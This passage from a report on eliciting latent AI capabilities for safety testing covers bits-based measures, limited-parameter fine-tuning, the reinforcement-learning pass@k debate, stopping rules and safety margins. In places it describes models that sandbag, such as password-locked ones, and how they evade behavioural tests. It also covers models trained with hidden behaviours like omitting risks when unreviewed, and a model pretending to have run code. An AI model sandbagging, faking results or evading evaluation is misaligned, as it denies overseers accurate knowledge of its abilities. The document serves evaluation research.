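Suppose two models each start with a loss of 2.0 bits per example and end at 0.4 after 1,000 examples. The first improves almost at once, with its loss going from 2.0 to 1.0, 0.5, 0.5 and then 0.4, where it stays. The second improves steadily from the first example to the last.

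| | Fast model | Steady model |
|---|---|---|
| Losses on first sight, added up | 402.4 bits | about 1,200 bits |
| 1,000 × final loss | 400 bits | 400 bits |
| Excess description length | 2.4 bits | about 800 bits |

Comparing scores before and after training would not distinguish the two models. But the fast model had almost finished improving after four examples, which suggests that it already had the ability and needed only a cue to use it. The steady model learned something from nearly every example.

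One demonstration can be enough when a model has the ability but lacks the context. As Donoway and colleagues point out, reasonable replies to "What is 2 + 2?" include "4", "a simple addition problem" and "2 × 2". Suppose a model has eight equally likely ways to interpret a set of questions, each leading to a different answer. A single demonstration then takes log₂ 8 = 3 bits to encode, and it shows how to answer all the later questions.

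The paper's main theorem is that excess description length is never negative on average. The theorem assumes that the training and test examples are independent draws from the same source, and that training is "population-monotonic", which means that no update, on average, makes the model worse at predicting examples from that source. The expected loss on each new example equals the model's average loss at that stage of training. If no update makes this worse on average, the average loss at every stage is at least as high as the final one, so every difference the formula adds up is zero or more. Training can stop being population-monotonic if the updates are too large, or if it continues until the model memorizes its examples at the expense of new ones.

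The theorem makes it reasonable to speak of an amount of information absorbed, because it rules out negative values. Donoway and colleagues use simplified cases and experiments to argue that latent abilities take few bits and new ones take many, which the theorem doesn't show.

### What the number can and cannot pick up

Random labels are the simplest case. If someone assigns each question one of four answers at random, a well-calibrated model has a loss of 2 bits per example both before and after training. Over 1,000 examples the excess description length is 2,000 − 2,000 = 0, and more training won't raise it, because memorizing random answers doesn't help with new questions. Testers can check their measurements by shuffling the answers and confirming that the result falls to about zero.

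A small total number of bits doesn't prove that an ability was latent, because a model that has only begun to learn a new skill has also absorbed few bits. Donoway and colleagues therefore look at how the number of bits per example changes as the dataset grows. This number should fall from the start for a latent ability, since most of the improvement comes from the first few examples, but it may rise before it falls for a new one.

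Their model of teaching is a task made up of K separate concepts, where the trained model predicts well only on concepts it has seen. If learning a concept saves Δ bits on each question about it, then after n examples

> EDL ≈ KΔ × [1 − (1 + n/K) × e^(−n/K)]

With 100 concepts and a saving of one bit, this gives:

| Training examples | Total bits absorbed | Bits per example |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
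| 179 | 53 | 0.30 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.10 |

After ten examples the model has absorbed half a bit, less than the fast model above, but it still fails on about nine-tenths of the concepts. So testers have to compare the bits absorbed with the improvement, and they need datasets of several sizes to see whether the bits per example ever rise.

Learning the answer format can make a new ability look latent. If every answer must begin "The answer is", a model will learn those words within a few examples, whether or not it can do the task. Early examples then carry a lot of easily learned information, and the number of bits per example drops once the model has learned the format. It rises later as the model learns the task itself. A tester with a small dataset might see only the drop and conclude that the ability was latent. Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the part of the output that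 gives the answer, or teaching the format separately.

The measure also gives little weight to rare skills. If training teaches a rule that saves one bit on 1% of the test questions, it improves the average by only a hundredth of a bit. A dangerous skill could easily be a rare part of a larger subject. A single figure for all of chemistry could be close to zero even if training taught the model a dangerous procedure, so testers should measure the dangerous tasks separately.

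Donoway and colleagues summarize companion experiments in which Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 14 billion weights behaved much as the simplified cases predict on arithmetic and reasoning tasks. The number of bits per token fell throughout when the ability was latent and rose at first when it was new. Shuffling the labels brought the total close to zero. In the most convincing experiment, the researchers taught models a skill such as multiplication before training them on a task that used it. Teaching the skill first cut the information needed by a factor of roughly 10 to 100 and changed the pattern from that of teaching to that of elicitation.

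*Bits That Count* (2026) reports similar results with the same measure, on tasks that included reading comprehension, science questions and multi-step reasoning. In many cases, a few bits from a single example were enough for a model to reach a large share of its maximum performance. Eliciting an ability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching a model to perform at a comparable level.

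The multiplication experiment is good evidence because the researchers knew the model had the skill before the second round of training. But, as with password-locked models, the skill was complete and had recently been trained into the model. An unfinished ability that developed naturally might produce results anywhere between the two patterns.

### Training only a few parameters

Testers can also limit how much training can teach a model by letting it change only a few of the model's parameters. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the difference in performance between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Training thousands or tens of thousands of parameters recovered 95%.

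A hundred parameters stored in 32 bits each can hold at most 3,200 bits of information, about as much as a short paragraph of plain text. That leaves little room to teach a skill, so most of the recovered performance must have come from what the model already had. The 95% result is weaker evidence because ten thousand parameters could hold as much as 40,000 characters of text, enough for a fairly detailed manual.

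These are upper limits, and training rarely comes close to them. Donoway and colleagues looked at how many bits a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra parameters trained while the model's original weights stay fixed, can absorb before it starts to do worse than full fine-tuning. Performance began to drop at about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per parameter when the ability was latent, and at more than 1 bit per parameter when it was new. To use this as a test, a tester would have to try smaller and smaller adapters until performance dropped, because the steady model's 800 bits, spread over an adapter with a million parameters, come to 0.0008 bits per parameter, far below either limit. Donoway and colleagues say the theoretical basis for these limits and their exact values are still open questions.

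Kane, Jiao and colleagues adapted the idea in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (November 2026) to look for behaviors that appear only in unusual circumstances. They fine-tune a model on blatant examples of a behavior, changing only a random fraction of the adapter's parameters, then divide the model's score for that behavior by the score it gets when training can change the whole adapter. This ratio should be higher if the model already tended to behave that way.

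Researchers built five models with known hidden behaviors, such as failing to mention obvious risks when the instructions implied that nobody would review the replies. Ten kinds of attack using planted text or invented characters failed to distinguish these models from harmless controls. Fine-tuning 5% of the parameters did distinguish them, because in all five pairs the model with the hidden behavior then showed it more strongly than its control. When training could change very few parameters, neither model learned anything, and when it could change too many, the control caught up.

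Gemma3-27b-it, an open model from Google, already tended to express apparent distress after several turns of conversation. Training 5% of the parameters made it do so about as much as training the whole adapter did. Two control behaviors, replying to English questions in modern Greek and mentioning birds in almost every sentence, required training at least 25% to reach a similar degree. The result was even clearer for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sometimes pretends to have run code. Training 5% produced 64% of the full effect for that behavior, and none of it for angry outbursts or recommending hard drugs.

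The 5% figure varies, even for one behavior in one model. When Kane and colleagues compared Gemma with two other models, Gemma needed 15–25% to recover its distress, but the other two did not recover theirs with 25% or less. A tester can therefore learn something by comparing a model with suitable controls, but not from a percentage alone.

These results also concern behaviors more than skills. Kane and colleagues chose things the models could already do and did at different rates. Gemma can presumably write Greek, so training only had to teach it the habit of answering English questions in Greek. Anyone who treated 5% as a sign of a latent ability and 25% as a sign of a taught one would wrongly conclude that Gemma had learned Greek during the experiment. The method may help auditors who suspect a particular bad habit, although Kane and colleagues have not compared it with other methods in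 a realistic audit. The method has not yet been used to test whether a model can do something difficult.

### The dispute over reinforcement learning

Excess description length so far applies only to supervised fine-tuning. Much of AI models' recent progress in mathematics and programming has come from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each answer. Researchers disagree about whether this training teaches models to solve new problems or makes them more reliable on problems they could already solve.

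Researchers mostly test whether training revealed an ability or taught it by giving the original model repeated attempts. If it solves a problem at least once in k tries, they count the problem as within its reach. A model's pass@k score is the share of problems it solves at least once in k tries. Repeated sampling has an advantage over fine-tuning as a test of latent ability, because sampling more answers cannot teach the original model anything.

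*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models did better when each model had one attempt per problem, but the original models did better when each had tens or hundreds. On one set of mathematics problems, an original model with 32 billion weights scored about nine points higher than its trained version at 128 attempts. In another experiment, training raised the score for a single attempt from 26.1% to 42.5% but lowered the score for 256 attempts.

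Yue and colleagues concluded that the training had made correct answers more likely without adding new ways of reasoning, and had reduced the range of problems the models could solve. On one mathematics competition, the original model could also solve nearly all the problems that the trained model solved. It also assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions, though the researchers checked this on only two problems.

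With hundreds of attempts, a model might guess the right number, so the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems that the models sometimes solved. For 24 of 25 grade-school problems, the original model had produced at least one sound line of reasoning. The results for programming were similar, and guessing is very unlikely to produce a program that passes a full set of tests.

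By contrast, a model trained through distillation, on the written reasoning of the stronger DeepSeek-R1, stayed well ahead of the original model at every number of attempts. This is probably because the stronger model supplies solutions that the weaker one might never have found. Evaluators who fine-tune a model on another model's answers therefore run a greater risk of teaching it an ability rather than revealing one.

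Some researchers replied that the training runs had been too short. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, traces this argument to Liu and colleagues, who trained their model, ProRL, for longer. Others objected to the metric. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) argues that pass@256 can fall because models train too much on problems they already solve, regardless of what else they learn. Some problems that the original model had failed to solve became solvable during training. Chance could explain part of this, because a problem that a model solves once in 1,000 attempts has a 23% chance of being solved in any new set of 256. But when the researchers trained the model only on the hardest group of problems, pass@256 rose above the original model's score on two benchmarks, which is harder to explain by chance.

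Yang re-examined the original finding and found weaker evidence for it than first appeared. Across nine public models tested at the usual token limits, the original model clearly overtook the trained one in only one narrow case, and that result was no longer statistically significant after a correction for running many tests. Yue and colleagues had relied on four of the nine models. The token limit had a large effect because the original models wrote longer answers. An 8,000-token limit cut off 31% of one original model's answers but only 12% of its trained version's. For this pair, the original overtook the trained model with clear statistical support only when Yang raised the limit to 32,000.

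With that limit and 1,060 new competition problems, two trained models with 1.5 billion weights did fall behind their original, somewhere between 11 and 63 attempts. One of them was ProRL, so longer training did not remove the effect. Two models with 7 billion weights showed no clear loss within 128 attempts. Yang also trained a small model with four versions of reinforcement learning. All four fell behind at about 200 attempts and stayed behind up to 4,096. A version trained on worked solutions stayed ahead throughout, which agrees with what Yue and colleagues found for distillation.

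Results for individual problems complicate the idea that reinforcement learning only makes a model more reliable. Before ProRL training, the model solved each of two competition problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After training, it solved one of them 105 times and the other not at all. Among the hard problems it had rarely solved before, its success rate rose severalfold on most of those it could still solve. But on 2–3% of problems its success rate fell to zero, usually because it had settled on one wrong answer. It still failed on most of these problems when Yang gave it the beginning of a correct solution.

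This small group accounts for all of the loss at large numbers of attempts. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 92% chance of at least one success in 256 tries, but if training lowers its success rate to 0.01%, the chance is only 2.5%. So when an original model overtakes a trained one, it shows that training made some problems much harder for the model to solve, but it doesn't rule out that training made others solvable for the first time.

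A rise in pass@256, the share of problems a model solves within 256 tries, doesn't prove that training taught an ability either. Bangera and Gupta (November 2026) found in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* that reinforcement learning raised first-try accuracy from 58.0% to 61.3% and pass@256 from 94.5% to 96.9%. They take this as proof that the model already had the knowledge. That is reasonable for the 94.5% it could solve before training, but it doesn't explain the extra 2.4 points.

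They also used simple classifiers to detect planted reasoning mistakes from the model's internal activity. The classifiers did about equally well at 13 stages of training, which suggests that the model was not getting better at representing such mistakes. Its internal activity changed most clearly at the point where it gave its final answer. This fits the view that training mostly affected which solution the model chose. But training raised first-try accuracy by only 3.3 points, so the model may not have had much chance to learn anything.

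As of late 2026, the evidence supports a modest version of Yue and colleagues' claim. In short reinforcement learning runs on small models, most of the improvement comes from problems the original model could already solve occasionally. The stronger claim, that reinforcement learning cannot take a model beyond what it could already do, looks wrong or at least unproven. All this evidence comes from models with at most 32 billion weights, and Yue and colleagues left open whether much more training would change the result. Evaluators should therefore not assume that a long reinforcement learning run on a leading model only reveals abilities the model already had.

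### Where to put the line

All of these measures depend on the training or sampling procedure as well as the model. Suppose a tester repeats the training of the fast model from the earlier example with much smaller updates, so that its loss falls steadily from 2.0 to 0.4 over the first 100 examples and then stays there. The model would absorb about 80 bits instead of 2.4, although its starting ability was the same. Donoway and colleagues accept this dependence because training methods differ in how efficiently they use data, and they advise keeping the method fixed when comparing results.

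Because the number of bits depends on the training method, a low number is more informative to an evaluator than a high one. If one ordinary training method brings out an ability with 3 bits, then 3 bits are enough. If it takes 800 bits, a better method might need far fewer, just as a model that fails a test might pass with a better prompt. A model that could resist its own training would also improve slowly, so its latent ability would look like a taught one. Testers have to rule out some methods, since a procedure that replaced the model with a better one after the first example would need very few bits.

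A low number of bits can still mean that training taught the model something new. A ten-digit phone number contains about 33 bits. If a model learns one from a single training example, its loss falls at once and the number of bits per example declines from then on, just as with a latent ability, even though the model didn't know the phone number before. A model might also lack a dangerous ability only because it is missing a small fact, such as the right temperature for a reaction.

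No single cut-off will therefore separate latent abilities from taught ones. Suppose a third model absorbs 60 bits while learning a task. If preparing a model in advance reduces the bits it must absorb for an 800-bit task by a factor of 10 to 100, a latent version of that task might take 8 to 80 bits. But 60 bits is also less information than two phone numbers contain, so the model could have learned a small task from scratch. The evaluator would need to know how many bits a model that lacks the ability must absorb to learn the task, which requires a control model that really does lack it.

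Giving a model repeated attempts raises the same difficulty. Yue and colleagues used up to 1,024 attempts in some cases, and note that with an astronomical number, even choosing words at random would eventually produce a correct solution. A particular 500-token solution from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens would turn up by chance about once in 10^2,500 attempts. Everyone agrees that success this rare would not count as an ability, while most people would probably accept one success in ten. The evaluator has to choose a threshold between these rates, and what that choice implies about the model is partly a philosophical question.

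An evaluator concerned that someone might steal the model often doesn't need to decide whether training revealed an ability or taught it. They can report the training data and method that were enough to produce the ability, and consider whether a thief could obtain them. If the model lacked only a reaction temperature that appears in any textbook, it makes little practical difference that the model had to learn it. An evaluator concerned with what the model might do unasked needs to know whether it could find that temperature itself in deployment, which can't be determined from the number of bits or the number of attempts.

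## Deciding when to stop and how to state the result

Evaluators can almost always try another prompt, scaffold or training run, so a team that wants to report a failure has to decide when to stop. Readers need to know why the team stopped, because a failure recorded when the money ran out is weaker evidence that the model cannot do the task than one recorded after every promising idea had failed.

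### Reasons for stopping

The simplest rule is to stop when the money or the time with the model runs out. METR designed its example protocol for testing autonomous models so that a small team could finish in about a month for a few million dollars. A fixed budget keeps testers from quitting early because they like the result, and outsiders can check whether they spent it. But the result shows only what one team managed within that budget, and a team may need longer to learn to use a new kind of model well than it needed for the last one.

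Teams also stop when scores level off. A plateau suggests that more of the same effort won't help much, but it may reflect the limits of the method rather than the model. On the critique task in the password-lock experiments, scores stopped rising after a few demonstrations although the model was capable of much better work. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) reports a similar problem with scaffolds. GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, improved somewhat with scaffolds it built for itself but reached high scores only with scaffolds that stronger models built for it. Testers who tried only its own scaffolds would have badly underestimated the score it could reach.

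They could also make the opposite mistake and credit the high score to the small model alone. The best scaffolds turned regularities in the benchmark into explicit rules and used fixed procedures to work out answers, so the stronger model had done some of the reasoning in advance. The combined score of the small model and scaffold is the right measure if an attacker could get the same scaffold, but it is much weaker evidence of what the small model could do alone.

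Under METR's rule for sorting failures, a team can stop when it has fixed the spurious ones and addressed the main causes of the rest. By then, the easy, general fixes are probably used up. The rule depends on the judgment of the people reading the records, though, and they may see a limit of the model where someone with a better idea would see a bug. METR therefore suggests checks that don't depend on any single failure. A low score even on easy tasks may mean that the elicitation was poor. The team can also run its whole procedure on a model whose abilities are well known, such as GPT-4, and see whether the score is reasonable.

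The most demanding rule is to stop when another team could not do better. Under METR's protocol, evaluators consider whether another team could "rapidly and predictably" improve the score. If a second team does improve it, the first stopped too early, but a second failure strengthens the negative result because the new team brings its own habits and ideas. Still, both teams may have read the same papers and missed the same trick, as any two teams would have missed GPT-3's step-by-step reasoning in the model's first weeks.

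All these rules also have to account for chance. If a safety argument needs 95% confidence that a model is below some threshold, METR's protocol has the team repeat the tasks until the whole confidence interval is below the threshold, or treat the model as above it. The team must correct for stopping early, since each extra check of the data is another chance to get a reassuring result by accident. More runs make the score more precise, but they don't show how the model would score with methods nobody tried.

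### METR's evaluation of o1

In 2024, METR had about ten days to test o1-preview and o1-mini, the first OpenAI models trained to reason at length before answering. It ran them on its tasks for autonomous work and AI research. Neither did better than the best public model METR had evaluated, but METR said it "could not confidently upper-bound their capabilities".

It had three reasons. The models' reasoning and planning looked strong to the people who examined their work. A little work on the scaffold had substantially raised the models' performance. Even after that work, many of the remaining failures looked fixable, and scores were still improving when time ran out.

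METR later tested an early version of the full o1. In an online discussion, one commentator took 70% of the failures to be spurious. A METR staff member replied that METR used "spurious" broadly, and that about half of such failures in earlier models could be fixed with little effort. If the same was true of o1, a little more work would have fixed about 35% of all the failures. Some of those runs would then have failed at a later step, but the score would probably have risen. The staff member added that other people's scaffolds had substantially improved o1-preview's coding after its release. This supports METR's decision not to name an upper limit.

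That decision was honest, but a company deciding whether to release a model needs some idea of the upper limit of its abilities. More time would have helped, although commentators worried that warnings would come too late if testers needed weeks to learn how to test each new model.

In its November 2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR went further and treated its benchmark estimates as rough upper limits on what the model could do in the real world, because it had found that agents improve fairly smoothly and rarely do as well in real use as on benchmarks. Weak elicitation may make a benchmark score too low, but the score also overstates performance on real work, and METR judged that the second error was larger. That judgment is plausible for general software work but less reassuring about a narrow dangerous skill that the benchmark doesn't test. METR also relied on OpenAI's assurance that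 the company had not artificially suppressed the relevant abilities.

### Adding a safety margin

A safety margin is an amount added to a measured score to allow for ability that further effort might bring out. METR (2024) argues for one because the developer may improve the model before the next round of tests, and reckless or malicious outsiders may improve it too, especially if they steal the weights.

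METR's protocol first turns the results into a single number. It sorts tasks into seven levels by how long they take a person. Tasks at level 0 take one to four minutes, and each level is four times as long as the one before. The evaluator averages the success rates within each level and adds up the seven averages to get a total, L. The model's time horizon in hours is then

> H = 4^L / 60

In one of METR's examples, a model succeeds on 100%, 94%, 80%, 50% and 10% of tasks at the first five levels and on none at the last two, so L = 3.34 and H is about 1.7 hours. Suppose, for illustration, that the evaluator expects further elicitation to add half a level. That would double the horizon, so the evaluator would compare about 3.4 hours with the threshold for extra safeguards.

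METR had no general rule it felt able to defend for turning scores into safeguards. As a very cautious starting point, it suggested that a model with a measured horizon below one hour was unlikely to pose more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophe, even after developers scaled it up fourfold. Leading models have since gone well past one hour on METR's newer measure, so this threshold is little help in assessing them.

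METR ran its own experiments to suggest how large the margin should be. OpenAI's post-training added 26 percentage points to GPT-4's score on METR's tasks, and METR's further work added another 8. By those figures, a team needs a much larger margin when testing a raw pretrained model than when testing a finished one. METR says that such figures allow only "very approximate estimates" of what more elicitation would achieve. They also can't be applied unchanged to other tests, because adding 8 points to a score of 2% would make it five times as high, and adding 8 to a score of 95% would give an impossible 103%.

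Lowering the pass mark also builds in a margin. Under Anthropic's 2023 policy, a model passed a task if it succeeded 10% of the time, and reached a threshold if it passed half of the tasks. A low pass mark works well for abilities that already show up occasionally, but it doesn't help detect an ability when the model scores zero until someone finds the right method.

At the end of the work, METR asks the evaluators to declare two things:

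- They do not know of any easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, and do not think another team is likely to improve its test score significantly.
- They believe that any safety margin they calculated is large enough, so that their projection will not significantly underestimate what the model can do with more elicitation, scale or time.

Declarations make particular people answerable for the result. But the first declaration concerns what the team knows, so a team that has tried very little may find it easy to make sincerely. METR says that, ideally, another team would later try to beat the score, and someone would compare the projection with how agents actually perform. Without those checks, nobody would learn whether a team's margins were usually too small.

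### Measuring gains as training compute

A margin would be easier to choose if gains from prompts, tools and fine-tuning had a common unit. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed one called the compute-equivalent gain. It is an estimate of the factor by which training compute would have to increase for a model to get the same score without the enhancement. If adding a scaffold raises a model's score as much as training with five times the compute would, the gain is 5.

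In one of their cases, a model with 6 billion weights wrote 100 solutions to each of a set of school maths problems, and a second model, trained to judge solutions, picked the best. This did better than a model with 175 billion weights that had been fine-tuned on the same problems and answered directly. The larger model had taken about 26 times as much compute to train, so the gain was equivalent to a more than 26-fold increase in training compute.

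Davidson and colleagues did no experiments of their own and worked out such figures from published results:

| Method | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Running cost, compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for step-by-step reasoning | More than 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 times |
| Training to use a web browser | More than 13 on one set of questions | About 0.01% | The same |
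| Picking the best of 100 solutions | More than 26 on one maths benchmark | About 0.05% | 200 times |
| An elaborate agent scaffold | More than 10 on one programming benchmark | None | About 80 times |
| Training on a stronger model's answers | About 10 on a range of benchmarks | About 2.5% | The same |

Most of the surveyed methods improved performance by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and the fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. Anthropic decided to repeat its full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute. By these figures, one good method could match that increase on some tasks without new pretraining, and people outside the company might be able to afford it.

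The unit has serious problems, most of which Davidson and colleagues discuss. More training compute usually makes a model better at many things, while teaching it to use a calculator improves only its arithmetic. A gain can also look very large only because extra training barely helps on the chosen benchmark. When Davidson's team fitted a simple curve to one set of maths results, the gain was 1,200,000, which they thought implausible. For agents that browse the web or run code, the number often has no meaning, because no amount of training would let a model do those things without tools.

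Two methods that each give a 10-fold gain probably give less than a 100-fold gain when combined, and Davidson and colleagues had too little data to say how much less. An evaluator needs that figure to set a margin for all the methods people might combine over the next year. The team recommended a safety buffer but did not calculate its size. In a follow-up, *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, Eli and Joel tried to forecast later gains, but they described the work as incomplete and involving a good deal of guesswork.

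Reasoning models then brought a large gain that evaluators of earlier models would have had to allow for. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (August 2025) estimated that o1 did as well on a set of graduate-level science questions as GPT-4o would have done with about nine times the training compute. Across several pairs of models from OpenAI and Anthropic, the gain was equivalent to around 10 times the training compute, with estimates ranging from 1 to 100 times. For Anthropic's models, about half of the gain came from the training and half from letting the model reason for longer. About 10% of the benchmarks checked showed essentially no improvement, including one in which models guess where someone took a photograph. A single tenfold margin would therefore be too large for some abilities and too small for others.

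*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites a "purported" threefold yearly gain in effective compute from improvements after training. At that rate, a model tested today would need a margin of about 1.7 times in effective compute to cover the next six months. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a higher figure for all improvements in training methods and data together, with a best guess of tenfold a year and an 80% chance that the true rate is between 2 and 50 times. That figure is a poor guide to a margin because much of the progress goes into training new models and can't be added to an old one. The author also notes that existing estimates don't fully capture post-training gains, which evaluators most need, and that some gains grow with the scale of training. A margin measured on small models could therefore be too small for large ones.

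### What published evaluations disclose

Readers can judge a negative result only if they know how hard the evaluators tried. Gringras and Salahshoor, whose audit found that about half of abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" in general, also measured how much the papers disclose. They started with 112,303 papers published between January 2022 and April 2026 whose records mentioned language models, and kept the 18,574 that tested a named model on an applied task. They obtained usable full texts for 4,766 of these. They used an AI model to extract the details and coded a sample by hand to estimate the model's errors.

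| Detail | Share of full-text papers that report it, where it applies |
|---|---|
| How the researchers prompted the model | 71.9% |
| Whether reasoning was on or off | 21.2% |
| When they ran the evaluation | 18.4% |
| Whether the model had tools | 5.6% |
| Every setting in the audit that applied | 1.2% |

The last figure rose from 0.6% for 2023 papers to 3.0% for 2026 papers. Researchers who omit a detail may still have elicited the model well, but readers cannot tell whether they did.

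Many papers also tested models that were well behind the best available. Gringras and Salahshoor measured the gap on an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks. The median paper's best model was 10.45 points behind the leading model at the time of testing, or about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap grew by about four points a year. The 10.45-point figure is doubtful because, for most papers, they had to assume that testing took place 180 days before publication. Among the 746 papers that gave a usable date, the median gap was 3.52 points, so it still looks safe to conclude that papers tended to test models behind the leader.

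Gringras and Salahshoor found no evidence that papers reporting failure used weaker models. Papers with negative conclusions used models that were, if anything, slightly closer to the frontier than those in papers with positive ones, and the difference was small enough to be due to chance. They also illustrate how several kinds of weak elicitation could add up. In their example, nine downgrades, such as less reasoning and fewer tools, lower Claude Opus 4.6's score on a set of software problems from 80.8% to 9.9%. Only three of the nine steps rest on direct measurements, and those three also involve a change to an older model, so the example shows how losses compound but gives little evidence of how large they usually are.

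AI companies disclose some of their testing choices. OpenAI has said that it tests capabilities at the highest reasoning setting and that it counted GPT-6 Astra's refusals as successes. Both choices raise the score. But readers can't tell from these disclosures whether anyone trained the model on the dangerous task itself, or how many hours people spent trying to get it to succeed.

In *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, a former OpenAI employee complained about the lack of safety tests on models trained for specific dangerous tasks. Only OpenAI had promised such tests, and its public reports gave limited evidence that it was running them. OpenAI's later worst-case study of gpt-oss tested versions trained for biology and cybersecurity, but not for AI self-improvement, because OpenAI judged the model too weak in that area for training to matter.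 That is a reasonable basis for skipping the training, provided the judgment doesn't itself come from weak elicitation.

In the discussion of the complaint, someone who helped start work on dangerous-capability tests in 2022 recalled warning that the tests would be "worse than useless" if fine-tuning never became an important part of them. Colleagues agreed that fine-tuning would come eventually and used weaker methods in the meantime, but almost three years later it was still not the norm. Another participant objected that a model's most capable version doesn't exist on release day, because people keep building better scaffolds. That is true, but companies sometimes already have specialized versions in-house, and according to one reply, they did not seem to be testing those either.

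### A verdict and a curve

Take the evaluator in the first section's invented example who could fine-tune the model on no more than 10 demonstrations. The shortest way to report the result is:

> The model cannot do the task.

The same evaluator could instead write:

> We set the pass mark at 50%. The model scored 4% when we just asked it to do the task, 20% with our scaffold, and 35% after we also fine-tuned it on 10 demonstrations. The score was still rising when our two weeks of access ended and we had to stop. We did not try more demonstrations or reinforcement learning. We think someone with 1,000 good demonstrations could probably get the model to pass.

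Both statements describe the same work. A company worried about ordinary users can see from the longer one that they might get 20%, and a government worried about a well-funded thief can see that 35% is probably too low. A reader who thinks 50% is the wrong pass mark can apply another. The longer statement also separates what the evaluator measured from what they expect, so a reader can accept the scores but dispute the forecast.

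Even with a set of scores, someone still has to decide whether to release the model. Readers can also infer more from the scores than the evaluator knows. The next training run might add nothing even if scores have risen from 4% to 20% to 35%, and a scaffold and 10 demonstrations can't be placed on a single scale of effort. For dangerous tasks, evaluators may have to keep some details private, because a list of what worked would also help an attacker.

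If another team later fine-tunes the model on 1,000 demonstrations and gets 60%, the short statement will look like a mistake, and readers won't be able to tell from it what went wrong. The longer statement will still be true, and its forecast will have been correct. After a few dozen such forecasts, readers would know how much to trust the forecasting team's margins.

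## What an effort budget says about latent ability and latent knowledge

Two evaluators can accept the same scores and still disagree about the model. In the invented example from the first section, the model scored 4% when simply asked to do the task and 60% after fine-tuning on 1,000 demonstrations. One evaluator might think the model could do the task all along, while the other thinks the demonstrations taught it. More scores of the same kind may never settle this, because the evaluators disagree about what it means for a model to have an ability.

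### Ability as success when the model tries

In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin develop the account mentioned earlier, that a system has an ability if and only if it would reliably succeed if it "tried". They illustrate it with an imaginary man, Kevin, who has to tell Ming vases from forgeries. To have this ability, Kevin must be right reliably, because one correct verdict could be luck.

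Kevin may also do badly because the room is dark or he is distracted. These conditions lower his performance but not his competence.

He may even get a perfect score without the skill if he has memorized the vases in the test. Similarly, a model told to answer "57" to every question will be right when asked for 23 + 34. A less artificial case is BERT, an early language model. It scored well at judging whether one statement follows from another, but much of its success came from crude rules, such as saying yes when the statements shared enough words. It did worse on examples where those rules gave the wrong answer.

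To cover all these cases, Harding and Sharadin propose roughly this definition:

> Model M can do X if and only if, under some set of background conditions, M reliably succeeds at X whenever aiming at X is the best explanation of its output.

Background conditions are what a tester can vary around the model, such as the prompt, the tools and the method of choosing each word from the model's probabilities. A model has an ability if it can do the task under at least one set of these conditions. GPT-3 could therefore reason step by step before anyone had found the prompt that got it to do so.

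The clause about aiming stands in for trying without assuming that models have intentions. Harding and Sharadin suggest a test for it. If someone changes "23 + 34" to "24 + 34", a model that is adding should change its answer. If someone only rewords the question, it should give the same answer. The model instructed to say "57" fails because it gives that answer whatever the numbers are. Testers discard outputs that were not attempts and judge the model on the rest, so a refusal is no evidence of inability. If very few attempts remain, they are weak evidence of either ability or inability.

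This test would probably miss a good sandbagger. A password-locked model that imitates a weaker one gives different wrong answers to different sums, and much the same answer when someone rewords a question, just as an honest weak model would. A tester would therefore count its failures as sincere attempts. The model still has the ability under the definition, because the password is one of the possible background conditions, but a tester without the password can't establish that. Harding and Sharadin accept that behavior alone may not show what best explains an output, and that testers may have to look inside the model.

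The definition also sets no effort budget. A prompt that would take a century to find counts as much as a plain question. Harding and Sharadin want testers to try several sets of conditions, but the definition includes no rule for when to stop.

The definition also seems to allow prompts that teach the model. Greenblatt and colleagues excluded dictionaries from the prompt, for example, but the definition doesn't. A defender could reply that translating with a dictionary is a different ability. That is a fair reply, but someone still has to decide how much help turns one task into another.

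### Fine-tuning makes a different model

To say what a model can do, people have to agree on what counts as the model. Harding and Sharadin identify it by its parameters and architecture, and treat prompts, sampling methods and most scaffolds as surrounding conditions. They call this choice largely conventional. They advise counting as part of the model whatever evaluators hold fixed in all their tests, and accept that a very complex scaffold may amount to a new model.

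On this view, a tester can change the prompt and still be testing the same model, but fine-tuning creates a different one. If the fine-tuned model passes, that is only indirect evidence about what the original can do.

Harding and Sharadin see no difference in kind between fine-tuning a model and training a new one that starts from the old one's weights. But if fine-tuning succeeds with very little computing compared with the original training, they think this is some evidence that the original model already had the ability. They add that limited fine-tuning could be a practical alternative to searching for the best prompt, and that the amount of computing it takes might be a natural measure of how hard an ability is to elicit. They leave that idea to future work.

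Inferring that a model already had an ability because it needed little training works for password-locked models, where researchers know that a prompt would have brought out the same skill. It fails for the phone number in the earlier example, because the model could not have produced the number from any prompt that left it out. To conclude that the ability was already there, the tester therefore also needs some reason to think that the training supplied little of what the task requires.

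Identifying models by their parameters also doesn't separate revealing an ability from teaching one. If a tester puts four worked solutions in the prompt, the solutions count as background conditions, but training on the same solutions produces a new model. Any change to the weights does so, however small, while a prompt leaves the model unchanged even if it contains an entire dictionary. Identifying models this way is still useful because it requires evaluators to say which weights produced which score, but it doesn't show whether the training taught the model anything.

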